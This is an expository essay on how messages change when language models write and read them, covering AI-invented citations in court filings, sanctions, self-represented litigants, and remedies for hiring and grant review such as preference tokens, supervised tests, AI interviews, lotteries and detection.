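Agents running the same model can still get different results. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 pricing agents different instructions, the agent whose instructions mentioned selling more at lower prices earned more than its rival. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so whether instructions matter probably depends on the task.

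How much people should worry about both sides using the same model depends on what the receiver wants from its model. Two people haggling over a bike mainly need equally good agents, which two copies of the same model provide. An employer or a conference wants a separate opinion, and gets less of one from a model with the same habits as the sender's.

### What has happened in real use

Very little of this evidence comes from ordinary use. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), for example, is a simulated market with invented customers and businesses. *Project Deal* involved real people and 186 real deals worth just over $4,000, but the participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues.

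According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Walmart already uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Both sides use a model only when the supplier has one too. In conference peer review data, which cover real authors and reviewers, Sharma and colleagues found little sign that AI-assisted reviewers favoured papers for being AI-assisted.

Nobody seems to have documented a sender's model and a receiver's model tacitly coordinating in real use. Documenting this would be hard, because an investigator would need to know which model each side used and what would have happened with a different one.

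## Court filings: who vouches for a text that no one has read

A court can punish the person who signed a careless filing, whereas a recruiter can only reject a careless letter. The signer vouches for the text, meaning she asserts that she has checked it and will answer for what it says.

In US federal civil cases, anyone who signs a court filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to get it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves, and judges can sanction anyone who breaks it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made AI-invented citations famous, the judge wrote that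 "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court struck two fictitious cases from a brief and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. The lawyer denied that AI had written the passage, and the court never established where the citations came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court reiterated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

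### Three readers and one tool

A false citation normally has to get past three readers. The person who signs the brief checks it before filing it, the opponent searches it for weaknesses, and the judge or a clerk reads it before ruling. The opponent has the strongest motive to find a mistake.

Suppose that the signer, the opponent and the judge each miss a false citation 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of false citations get through. If all three rely on one tool that misses the same citations each time, up to 20% get through, because the second and third checks only repeat the first. If the signer and the judge use the tool but the opponent looks the cases up herself, the figure is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

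Now suppose that 1% of briefs drafted by lawyers and 5% of briefs drafted by models contain a false citation. These are the shares of all briefs in which it survives:

| | Three independent checks | One shared tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lawyer drafts** | 0.008% | 0.2% |
| **Model drafts** | 0.04% | 1% |

In this invented example, drafting with a model adds about 0.03 percentage points when the checks are independent and 0.8 when they aren't. Nearly all of the harm therefore comes from combining model drafting with checks that aren't independent.

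The first check failed in *Mata*, where the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers filed copies of the supposed opinions, which also came from ChatGPT, as Charlotin records in the online database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The error came out because the airline's lawyers had tried to find the cases.

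An opponent or judge's clerk who only has a model summarise the brief will learn which cases it cites, but not whether they exist, unless the tool looks them up. Software that can search real decisions can do this easily, so three readers with a decent tool should catch nearly every invented case.

False descriptions of real cases are harder to catch. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures measure how often the tools gave bad answers, not how often people missed the errors, and the tools have probably improved since.

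In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, such an error survived a correction. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief were fabricated and removed the quotation marks, but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The cases were real, so a tool that only confirmed their existence would have accepted both versions. Brinsa reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

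### A case with invented law on both sides

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute between a lawyer and a small city in Mississippi, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who admitted using AI without verifying the results and a local lawyer who signed the briefs without reviewing them. In November 2025 the court tried to find the cited cases and couldn't, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

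Two lawyers on each side had therefore skipped the first check, and the court had to do it for them. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four from the case. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and the other two $2,500 and $3,500, and barred those two from her district for two years. She also cancelled the trial, as 404 Media's *Judge learns lawyers on both sides of case used AI* reports.

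In *Withers*, both sides used models to write their filings, but nobody has shown that a model read them. People's failure to read the filings was enough to let the citations reach the judge.

### What the count of cases can show

By late November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court cases with hallucinated material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). When his database held some 1,400 cases, about three in five came from people without lawyers, according to *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, a blog post by the law firm DK Law.

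The number of cases Charlotin logs each quarter has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Some recent rulings may not have reached him yet. He largely credits better models for the decline and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

But Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. The count would therefore also fall if opponents and judges began to depend on the same models as the people filing, because they would miss more errors. Better models are the likelier explanation for a drop, since invented cases are easy to look up and judges now expect them, but the count alone can't confirm this. It is least informative about misdescribed cases like those in *Leiske*.

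Penalties vary widely. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an attorney who had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 for the time they spent on fabrications. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. But a federal appeals court in Chicago only reminded a lawyer to be careful after finding numerous false citations in a bankruptcy brief, over a dissent that called for sanctions (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*). Making the filer pay the opponent's fees seems to fit the harm best, because the person who skipped the checking then pays for the work it caused.

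### When the error reaches the ruling

An invented case does more damage in a judge's order than in a brief, because an order decides something and other people may cite it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, without looking them up. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as lawyers for the winning side often do in American courts. The wife raised the problem on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500.

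Two federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 because of errors that began in their offices. In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, against the rules of both the judge and the law school. Someone then made an early draft public by mistake, before anyone had checked its citations. Judge Julien Neals told the courts' administrative office that he withdrew it after the defence lawyers pointed out errors in a letter (Neals, 2025). In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the case file, and an unreviewed draft was again made public. Litigants found those errors too, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

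In both cases the parties caught the mistake, so the adversarial check also works on judges, provided the parties read what they receive. Wingate now requires a second independent review and a printed copy of every case cited, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The printing requirement ensures that someone finds each case, but not that anyone reads it. Neals put in writing his ban on using AI for drafting and research. His staff still use a citation checker that contains AI, but they are instructed to verify its work.

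### What judges and arbitrators may hand over

Neals's ban is his own policy. The interim guidance of July 2025 for federal judges, as he quotes it, allows "the use of and experimentation with AI tools", although Shah and Levy (2026) write in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that federal judges may not draft opinions with AI. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the guidance also tells judges not to delegate core judicial functions and to verify whatever AI produces. It suggests that they consider disclosing their use of AI but doesn't require it. Firmer rules may not come soon, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the rulemaking project. In England and Wales, official guidance accepts that judges may use AI to summarise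 text but advises against using it for legal research.

Researchers at Northwestern University asked 502 randomly chosen federal judges about their AI use in late 2025. Only 112 answered, and more than 60% of those had used AI in their judicial work, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Legal research was the main use for 30% of the users and document review for 15.5%. Fewer than 5% used it to draft, or to make or inform decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower.

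Research and document review are the tasks in which a judge would find a false citation. A judge who delegates this reading removes the third independent check, even if the judge obeys a rule against delegating the decision.

Some courts already use software for part of their reading. Three federal appeals courts use AI to check whether tens of thousands of filings comply with their formal rules, InternetUA reports. The start-up Learned Hand says trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its AI tool for judges.

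Arbitration, in which the parties hire a private decision-maker, has gone further. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The AI assesses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs it. If both parties' lawyers had models write their submissions, the human arbitrator could be the first person to read them in full, or could read little more than the draft award.

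### People without lawyers

Many people who file invented citations have nobody else to help them. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, says it is no wonder they depend on cheap AI tools when most Americans can't afford a lawyer. But she calls it "a scandal" that the tools have damaged so many of their cases.

More people are now going to federal court without a lawyer. For about two decades, roughly 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share was 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number brought by lawyers hardly changed. The growth was in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no growth in patent and securities cases.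 A commercial detector flagged AI-generated text in 18% of a sample of complaints from early 2026, including complaints by lawyers.

Outcomes stayed about the same, which suggests that AI didn't mainly encourage hopeless claims. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed around 60% before LLMs and 63% afterwards, and settlements went from about 20% to 23%. Outright wins remained below 1%. Because there were more cases, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, and some of those people presumably got money or a concession they wouldn't otherwise have got.

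*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares self-represented complaints that looked AI-written, based on their vocabulary and sentence patterns, with others from the same period. The AI-like complaints cited more law (a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4), but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson therefore distinguishes access to drafting, which AI seems to provide, from effective access, meaning a real chance of a remedy.

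The gap suggests that a judge can no longer take a complaint full of citations as a sign that someone has done legal work, much as employers stopped trusting tailored proposals. It doesn't show that AI made anyone's complaint worse, because people may turn to a chatbot with claims that lawyers have already refused. The flag is also only a proxy for AI use, and many recent cases are still pending.

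Courts and opponents are left to check the filings. By mid-2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and so on) on average in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before LLMs, according to Shah and Levy. Cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 to 22.5, so people without lawyers aren't the only source of the increase. In Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, employers' lawyers complain of longer cases and higher settlements. However, cases weren't taking longer to finish, so judges and their staff had apparently absorbed the extra work.

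Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to calling these people a burden and doubts that AI explains the rise. Household debt grew over the same period, and federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers cut back in 2025. The doubt about AI's role is a strong point, because everyone got access to LLMs at once, leaving Shah and Levy with no comparison group. They acknowledge that they can't identify a causal effect. The response's concern about false alarms from the AI detector is weaker, because in a direct test on legal text, the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023.

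AI probably helps more people get into court, and some of them get a settlement. There is no good evidence yet that it improves anyone's chances once there. A false citation can also cost a self-represented person far more than it costs a law firm. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that the opponents in one case won more than $66,000, the largest sanction against someone without a lawyer in Charlotin's database.

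### If neither party has read it

Most messages carry no certification like the one in Rule 11. A supplier's model might propose a contract in which clause 14 makes the buyer pay for returns, and the buyer's model might accept it. If nobody at either company has read that clause, has the buyer agreed to it?

Courts usually hold people to terms they signed without reading, and have long done so because the other side needs to be able to rely on a signature. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, extends this principle to software. It allows programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

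Agency law, which governs what one person can do on another's behalf, leads to a similar result. An employer can sometimes escape a deal that an employee had no authority to make. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as an agent. The buyer therefore can't easily argue that its model exceeded its authority. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a factual statement when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

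Mistakes are more difficult to handle. A party that enters a contract by mistake can sometimes get out of it if the other side knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), automated systems had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court judged whether anyone had known of a mistake by what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the trading program, and it held the platform to the trades. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but someone who tells a language model to get a good deal isn't thinking about individual clauses, so her thoughts wouldn't show whether she knew of a mistake in one of them.

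Philosophers of language disagree about whether a person must have such a thought to say something. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment that the speaker must defend if challenged and that others may rely on. On this account, a lawyer who signs an unread brief has asserted everything in it, including the invented cases. Rule 11 treats her in much the same way. By contrast, Paul Grice argues in *Meaning* (1957) that a speaker means something only if she intends to affect her audience, partly by getting them to recognise that intention. By that test, nobody meant clause 14, although it binds both companies.

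Contracts can work without anyone meaning each clause, because their main purpose is to settle who owes what. The commitment account also fits promises. J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that an insincere promise is still a promise. If a company uses a model to promise delivery by Friday, and the customer's model schedules work around that date, the company owes the delivery by then.

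An apology depends more than a court filing does on what the two people have in mind. Suppose Sam tells a model to apologise to Dana for missing her birthday, and sends the result unread. Dana's assistant shortens it to "Sam is sorry he missed your birthday." Sam has still apologised, because he decided to admit a fault and Dana has learned that he did. But if the full message said that he had been thinking all week about how she must have felt, that claim came from the model and not from Sam, whether or not it was true.

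Suppose that Sam's assistant apologises automatically whenever he misses an event, and that Dana's assistant files the message without showing it to her. Sam hasn't admitted anything, and no apology has reached Dana. Austin held that you can't warn people unless they hear and understand you, and the same seems true of apologising. Under Brandom's account, Sam could still be answerable for the message if Dana found it later, but that isn't what she would want from an apology.

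In an English criminal case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for "the most tear-jerking" victim personal statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Such a statement is supposed to tell the judge, in the victim's own words, how a crime has affected them. The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A signature could have made the mother answerable for the text, but the judge would still not have known which feelings in it were hers.

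## Ways to restore information and their costs

When readers can no longer learn much from a text, they can look for the same information elsewhere. Where to look depends on what is missing. An employer that can't tell who wants a job needs a different remedy from one that can't tell who would do it well. Neither remedy will restore the uncertainty lost when a model drops a "maybe" from an email.

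### Preference tokens

A preference token is a mark that an applicant can attach to an application to show special interest. Tokens are free to send, but each applicant gets only a few, however many letters she writes with a language model, so she has to choose which employers receive them.

Suppose she applies to 50 employers, five of which are her favourites. A model writes each employer a letter calling it her first choice. Employers learn nothing about her preferences from these letters, so each still has a 5 in 50, or 10%, chance of being one of her favourites. The table shows what employers learn if she also has tokens and gives them to her favourites first.

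| Tokens she has | Chance that an employer with a token is a favourite | Chance that an employer without one is a favourite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 4% |
| 25 | 20% | 0% |
| 50 | 10% | No employer is without one |

Economists have used tokens since 2006. New PhDs apply to about 80 employers each and can send tokens to two. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010) found that economics departments interviewed 31.5% of the candidates who sent them a token, compared with 24.7% of those who said they would have sent one if they had had another or had taken part. Liberal arts colleges, which often worry that applicants would rather be at a research university, accounted for most of the difference. Coles and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the tokens caused it, because candidates may have suited their top two choices better.

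Tokens can help even if every candidate would suit every employer equally well. In an example from the same paper, two firms each have time to interview one of two candidates. If the firms choose at random, they pick the same person half the time, and the other candidate gets no interview. If each candidate first sends one token to a randomly chosen firm, the firms pick the same person only a quarter of the time.

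An online dating experiment provides better evidence of cause. In *Propose with a rose*, Lee and Niederle (2014) gave 613 South Koreans virtual roses to attach to requests for a date. A random fifth of them got eight roses, and the rest got two. Attaching a rose raised the chance that the other person accepted by 3.3 percentage points, or 20%. Participants chose where to send their roses, so this estimate relies on adjusting for participants' desirability as partners. But the people randomly given eight roses also got more dates, which is harder to attribute to anything other than the roses.

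Tokens are now most common in American medicine, where new doctors send them when applying for residencies, the hospital posts in which they train for a specialty. Each applicant in internal medicine gets three "gold" and twelve "silver" tokens. According to AAIM's *2026-27 Tiered Program Signals for IM Residency Programs*, hospitals interviewed 41% of applicants who sent a gold token, 23% of those who sent a silver one and 3% of those who sent none. These gaps overstate the effect of a token, because applicants tend to send tokens where they already have a good chance. *Outcomes of the Internal Medicine Supplemental Application* found that tokens made an interview about three times as likely but had little or no effect on where applicants ended up.

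The number of tokens matters, much as in the table. Orthopaedic surgery introduced 30 per applicant. Of the 61 training programs that answered a survey for *The Value of Signaling an Orthopaedic Surgery Program*, 34 interviewed only applicants who had sent them a token. A token there is close to an entry requirement, so it does little to identify the keenest applicants. But a large allowance may reduce congestion, because applicants stop applying where they can't send a token. Valadez, Liang and colleagues report in *A Review of Program Signaling Effects, Perceptions, and Trends for Medical Residencies* that applications per person fell in orthopaedics and didn't change in obstetrics, which had 18 tokens, while total applications kept rising in urology, which had five. Three specialties are too few to establish whether large allowances reduce congestion.

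Using tokens takes no writing skill, but people with good advice use them better. In the dating experiment, 69% of women and 32% of men sent requests without a rose while they still had roses left, and about 30% of all roses went to very sought-after people who didn't respond to them. Tokens also don't remove other disadvantages. In internal medicine, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2026) reports median interview rates of 62% with a gold token and 11% without for applicants with an American MD, but 24% and 1% for graduates of foreign medical schools.

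The recruitment platform Greenhouse now lets applicants name one "dream job" a month, as Fortune (2025) reported. People can evade such a limit by opening several accounts, as Sam Yagan, then head of the dating site OkCupid, pointed out in Slate (2012). A profession with one central application system can prevent this much more easily than a commercial platform can.

### References and time in person

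Tokens show interest but not ability. A reference can show ability because somebody puts their name to it, as a lawyer does when signing a court brief. In the Knowledge at Wharton column, Judd Kessler describes an experiment in which he and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a short recommendation from their summer job supervisor. Their employment rose by 4.5% over the next year and their earnings by 4.9% over four years. Kessler argues that it doesn't matter whether AI wrote the recommendation, as long as the supervisor stands by it.

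References lose their value if supervisors recommend everyone, which is more tempting once a model can write the letter in seconds. They also favour people who have had a supervisor whose opinion employers respect. Kessler's other suggestion, meeting someone from the firm for coffee, restores a signal of interest that takes effort, but it is much harder for an applicant who lives far away or can't leave work.

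### Tests and interviews

An employer can also test ability directly instead of inferring it from letters. In a work sample, the applicant does a small piece of the job. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the correlation with later job performance at 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same questions. The estimate for unstructured interviews is 0.19.

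Most of that evidence predates LLMs, and a take-home test now has the same weakness as a letter. *Designing AI-Resistant Technical Evaluations* (2026), by Tristan Hume of Anthropic, describes a take-home programming test that his team had given to more than 1,000 engineers. Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants in the same time, and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best of them, so the team had to redesign the test. Supervising the test solves this problem, but applicants have to travel and take time off work, and the employer has to provide staff. If employees will use a model in the job, the employer can allow one in the test, but the task must leave room for a person to improve on what the model produces.

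Interviews take less staff time when AI leads them. Jabarian and Henkel studied applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Of those assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% got an offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI. People in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. In the current version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that the people hired were no less productive, so the extra offers don't seem to have been mistakes.

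On average, the AI covered more of the interview guide's topics than human recruiters did. It could also call at any hour, so quicker scheduling may explain part of the gain. When given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and they had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a person. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, 3.3% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of the other group.

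Using an AI interviewer saves the employer less than one might expect. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. Recruiters also took longer to decide about people they hadn't spoken to. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from first contact to a decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human interviewer. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. The firm would recover the setup cost after 8,475 interviews at the lowest AI price, but never at the highest. Where a human interview costs $6.37, the firm would recover it in fewer than 3,000 interviews even at the highest AI price.

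After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm that supplied the data. But *Better Together* (2025) reports a second randomised experiment at a different firm, with 36,862 applicants, in which an AI-assisted process raised the final-round pass rate by 20 percentage points.

Applicants can use AI during a phone interview too, with a second model transcribing each question and showing them an answer to read aloud. An interview reveals knowledge partly because applicants have only a few seconds to reply. This help makes a good quick answer weaker evidence of knowledge, just as ChatGPT made a good letter weaker evidence that the applicant had spent an afternoon writing it. Jabarian and Henkel mention applicants who read from a script as a problem for AI interviewers, but their main results don't show how many had help or how much it distorted the hiring decisions.

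How much an interview reveals when applicants read out a model's answers probably depends on the job. A call centre applicant still shows how well she speaks English, which is a large part of the work, but an engineer shows very little. Employers can guard against this by having applicants take the interview on site. A quarter of the applications in the experiment came from people who walked into a recruitment site, and those in the AI group took the AI interviewer's call there, where staff could watch for a second device. The drawback is travel, which is a burden for an applicant who lives two hours away.

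### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, a grant panel rejects the weak proposals, may fund a few outstanding ones directly, and draws lots among the rest. This saves effort on distinctions that reviewers can't make reliably, but it doesn't restore information. The reviewers in Yusuf's British data agreed only weakly, so the order of proposals near the cut-off already depends a lot on luck.

Gross and Bergstrom argue in *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions* (2019) that when few applicants can win, the total effort researchers spend on proposals may be worth about as much as the science the funder pays for. A lottery should reduce that effort, because polishing a proposal that is already good enough to qualify doesn't raise its chances.

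New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who answered, 63% approved of the lottery and 25% didn't. Most said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their application, perhaps because they still had to qualify for the draw. Support was lower for using a lottery for other kinds of grant, with 40% in favor and 37% opposed. The British Academy and the Swiss National Science Foundation have also introduced random selection in some decisions. It is much easier to measure whether applicants approve of a lottery than whether the science turns out as well.

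Lotteries help weaker and non-native writers, since style stops counting once a proposal is in the draw. They hurt people whose proposals were better than the others in the pool. Applicants can improve their odds by entering more than once, and models make this easier. If 40 proposals qualify for 10 grants, each has a 25% chance. A team that enters four versions of one project under different colleagues' names has a 70% chance of winning at least one grant. A lottery therefore needs a limit on applications, probably one that applies to teams as well as individuals.

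### Sending the notes

When the sender already has the information in a short form, the simplest remedy is to send that. If the project manager had sent the three notes instead of the 200-word email, the director would have had less to read and would have learned that the 5% might change.

A sender could send her notes instead of having a model expand them into a full message, but presumably doesn't because notes look abrupt. This is a convention, and two colleagues can agree to drop it. Dropping it is harder in a job application, where nobody wants to be the only one who sends a list. An employer can remove that worry by asking for five facts in a form instead of a letter. Non-native speakers could benefit most, because they could write in their own language and leave the translation to the reader's tool, though translation can also distort. An applicant can still have a model invent the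 notes, so this remedy protects what an honest sender means but doesn't stop a dishonest one.

A related idea is to show the original email beside the summary and link each line to the sentence it came from. The director could then have seen that "working with suppliers" came from a stock phrase. He still wouldn't have found the "maybe", because the first model had already removed it from the email. For that, he would have needed the sender's draft. Links also help only people who click on them, and someone with 80 unread emails asks for a summary to avoid reading the originals.

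Two programs that exchange data don't need prose. The manager's second note could be sent as a budget field (+5%), a status field (estimate) and a reason field (one quote outstanding). Giving certainty its own field makes a summariser less likely to lose it in rephrasing. But somebody has to decide in advance which fields exist, and any information without a field is lost. I know of no experiment that compares notes, linked summaries and structured fields with ordinary email when models are at both ends.

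### Agents that carry preferences

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious case for having AI on both sides. It argues that agents reduce the cost of finding out what people want, checking who they are and enforcing contracts, which makes new market designs practical.

In the medical residency match, applicants and hospitals rank each other after interviews, and a computer uses the rankings to assign tens of thousands of doctors at once. Few people would rank 500 employers this way by hand, but an agent could do so after a conversation with its user about pay, hours, commuting and preferred colleagues. The employer's agent could rank applicants in similar detail. The two sides could then find a good match that neither would have found by reading letters.

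As with cheap talk between people, this works only for preferences the sender has no reason to misstate. An agent's claim that its user is an excellent analyst is no more credible than her own. Richer communication would therefore improve the fit between people and jobs more than it would help employers find the most able applicants. Some preferences are also risky to share. An applicant who tells her agent that she would accept $50,000 will regret it if the agent tells the employer. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to add congestion and make prices harder to compare, and they leave open whether people would be better off overall.

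An early test gives little reason for confidence in exchanges between agents. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared a single automated judgement of each résumé with an exchange between a candidate's agent and an employer's agent. The two methods selected different applications, even when they selected similar numbers, and some of those selections didn't recur when the process was rerun. An applicant's result would therefore depend partly on chance, without the applicant being told. The experiment can't show which method chose better, because the résumés were constructed and nobody was hired. The employer's agent also had only the public job advertisement, without the private information that is supposed to make such exchanges valuable.

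### Disclosure, detection and bans

Rules about who can use a model are one way to try to restore the information a text used to carry. The mildest rule is to require disclosure. If readers know that a model drafted a letter, they can discount that letter without discounting other people's. But disclosure puts honest senders at a disadvantage. Zhu and Molnar found that readers thought much less of people who disclosed AI use and hardly suspected those who said nothing.

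Suppose 60 of 100 applicants use a model and 30 of them admit it. The 70 who say nothing include the other 30 users, so there is a 43% chance that an applicant who says nothing used one. Asking "Did you use AI?" will become even less useful as nearly everyone comes to use it. Asking what the model did would be better, since correcting grammar is very different from inventing the applicant's motives, but an employer can't check that answer either.

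Enforcing a ban on AI-written text requires detectors, which can wrongly flag people's own writing. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the exam essays, the rate fell to about 12%, so a ban enforced with these detectors would have given honest non-native writers a reason to start using a model.

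Newer methods, such as the detector in Shah and Levy's study and ICML's hidden marks, produce far fewer false accusations. Recruiters who rely on their own suspicion can't cite a similarly low error rate. In the Dutch cover-letter study, for example, recruiters guessed no better than chance.

Some recruiters now reject applicants because they suspect there is no real person behind the application. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports that 90% of surveyed recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they mistook for AI. Because this figure counts recruiters rather than candidates, the error could still be rare. A recruiter who wrongly suspected one real person in 200 would have a 92% chance of making the mistake at least once in 500 applications. But candidates rejected this way have no way of finding out why.

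A successful ban would have a drawback too. Cowgill and colleagues' work suggests that AI can make experts with weak English easier to recognise. A ban would take that help away from them, while native speakers would lose much less.

### Evaluators from several model families

If every employer's model makes the same mistake, an employer can average the scores of models from different companies. This makes it harder for applicants to write for one particular evaluator, and a preference that only one model has affects the score less. Prompts that tell a model to ignore authorship can reduce the bias further.

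The gain has a ceiling. If a share ρ of the variation in the evaluators' errors is common to all of them, n evaluators are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at one half, no number of models is worth more than two. A cheaper addition is to have a person read a random sample of the rejected applications. If 380 applicants are rejected and she reads 20 of them, she may notice a flaw that all the models share, such as a prejudice against career breaks. She will miss rare mistakes, and she has to read before looking at the scores.

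### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it restores | Cost to poor or non-native writers | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference tokens | Interest | Low, but good advice helps | Randomised in dating; correlations in two job markets |
| References | Ability | High for people without contacts | One randomised experiment with young workers |
| Supervised tests | Ability | Travel and time off work | Many studies, mostly from before LLMs |
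| AI-led interviews | Ability | Favours fluent speakers, but flexible hours help | Two large randomised experiments; little on applicants who use AI |
| Partial lotteries | Nothing, but may save effort | Low, since style counts for less | Mostly surveys of applicants |
| Notes, originals or structured data | Content and doubt | Low, and lower still with translation | No direct test |
| Agents that exchange preferences | Fit between person and job | High if better agents cost more | Theory and one test with constructed résumés |
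| Disclosure | How far to trust the wording | High if readers penalise honesty | Experiments on impressions, not on decisions |
| Detection and bans | Effort and skill in writing | High | Good on false alarms, weak on benefits |
| Several model families | A more independent judgement | Low | Simulations |

The remedies also differ in who can introduce them. A single employer can quickly set a supervised test or replace the letter with a form. It can't introduce preference tokens alone, because an applicant could give one to every employer that ran its own scheme. Tokens need a body that most applicants and employers already use, as there is for doctors and economists but not for most other job seekers.
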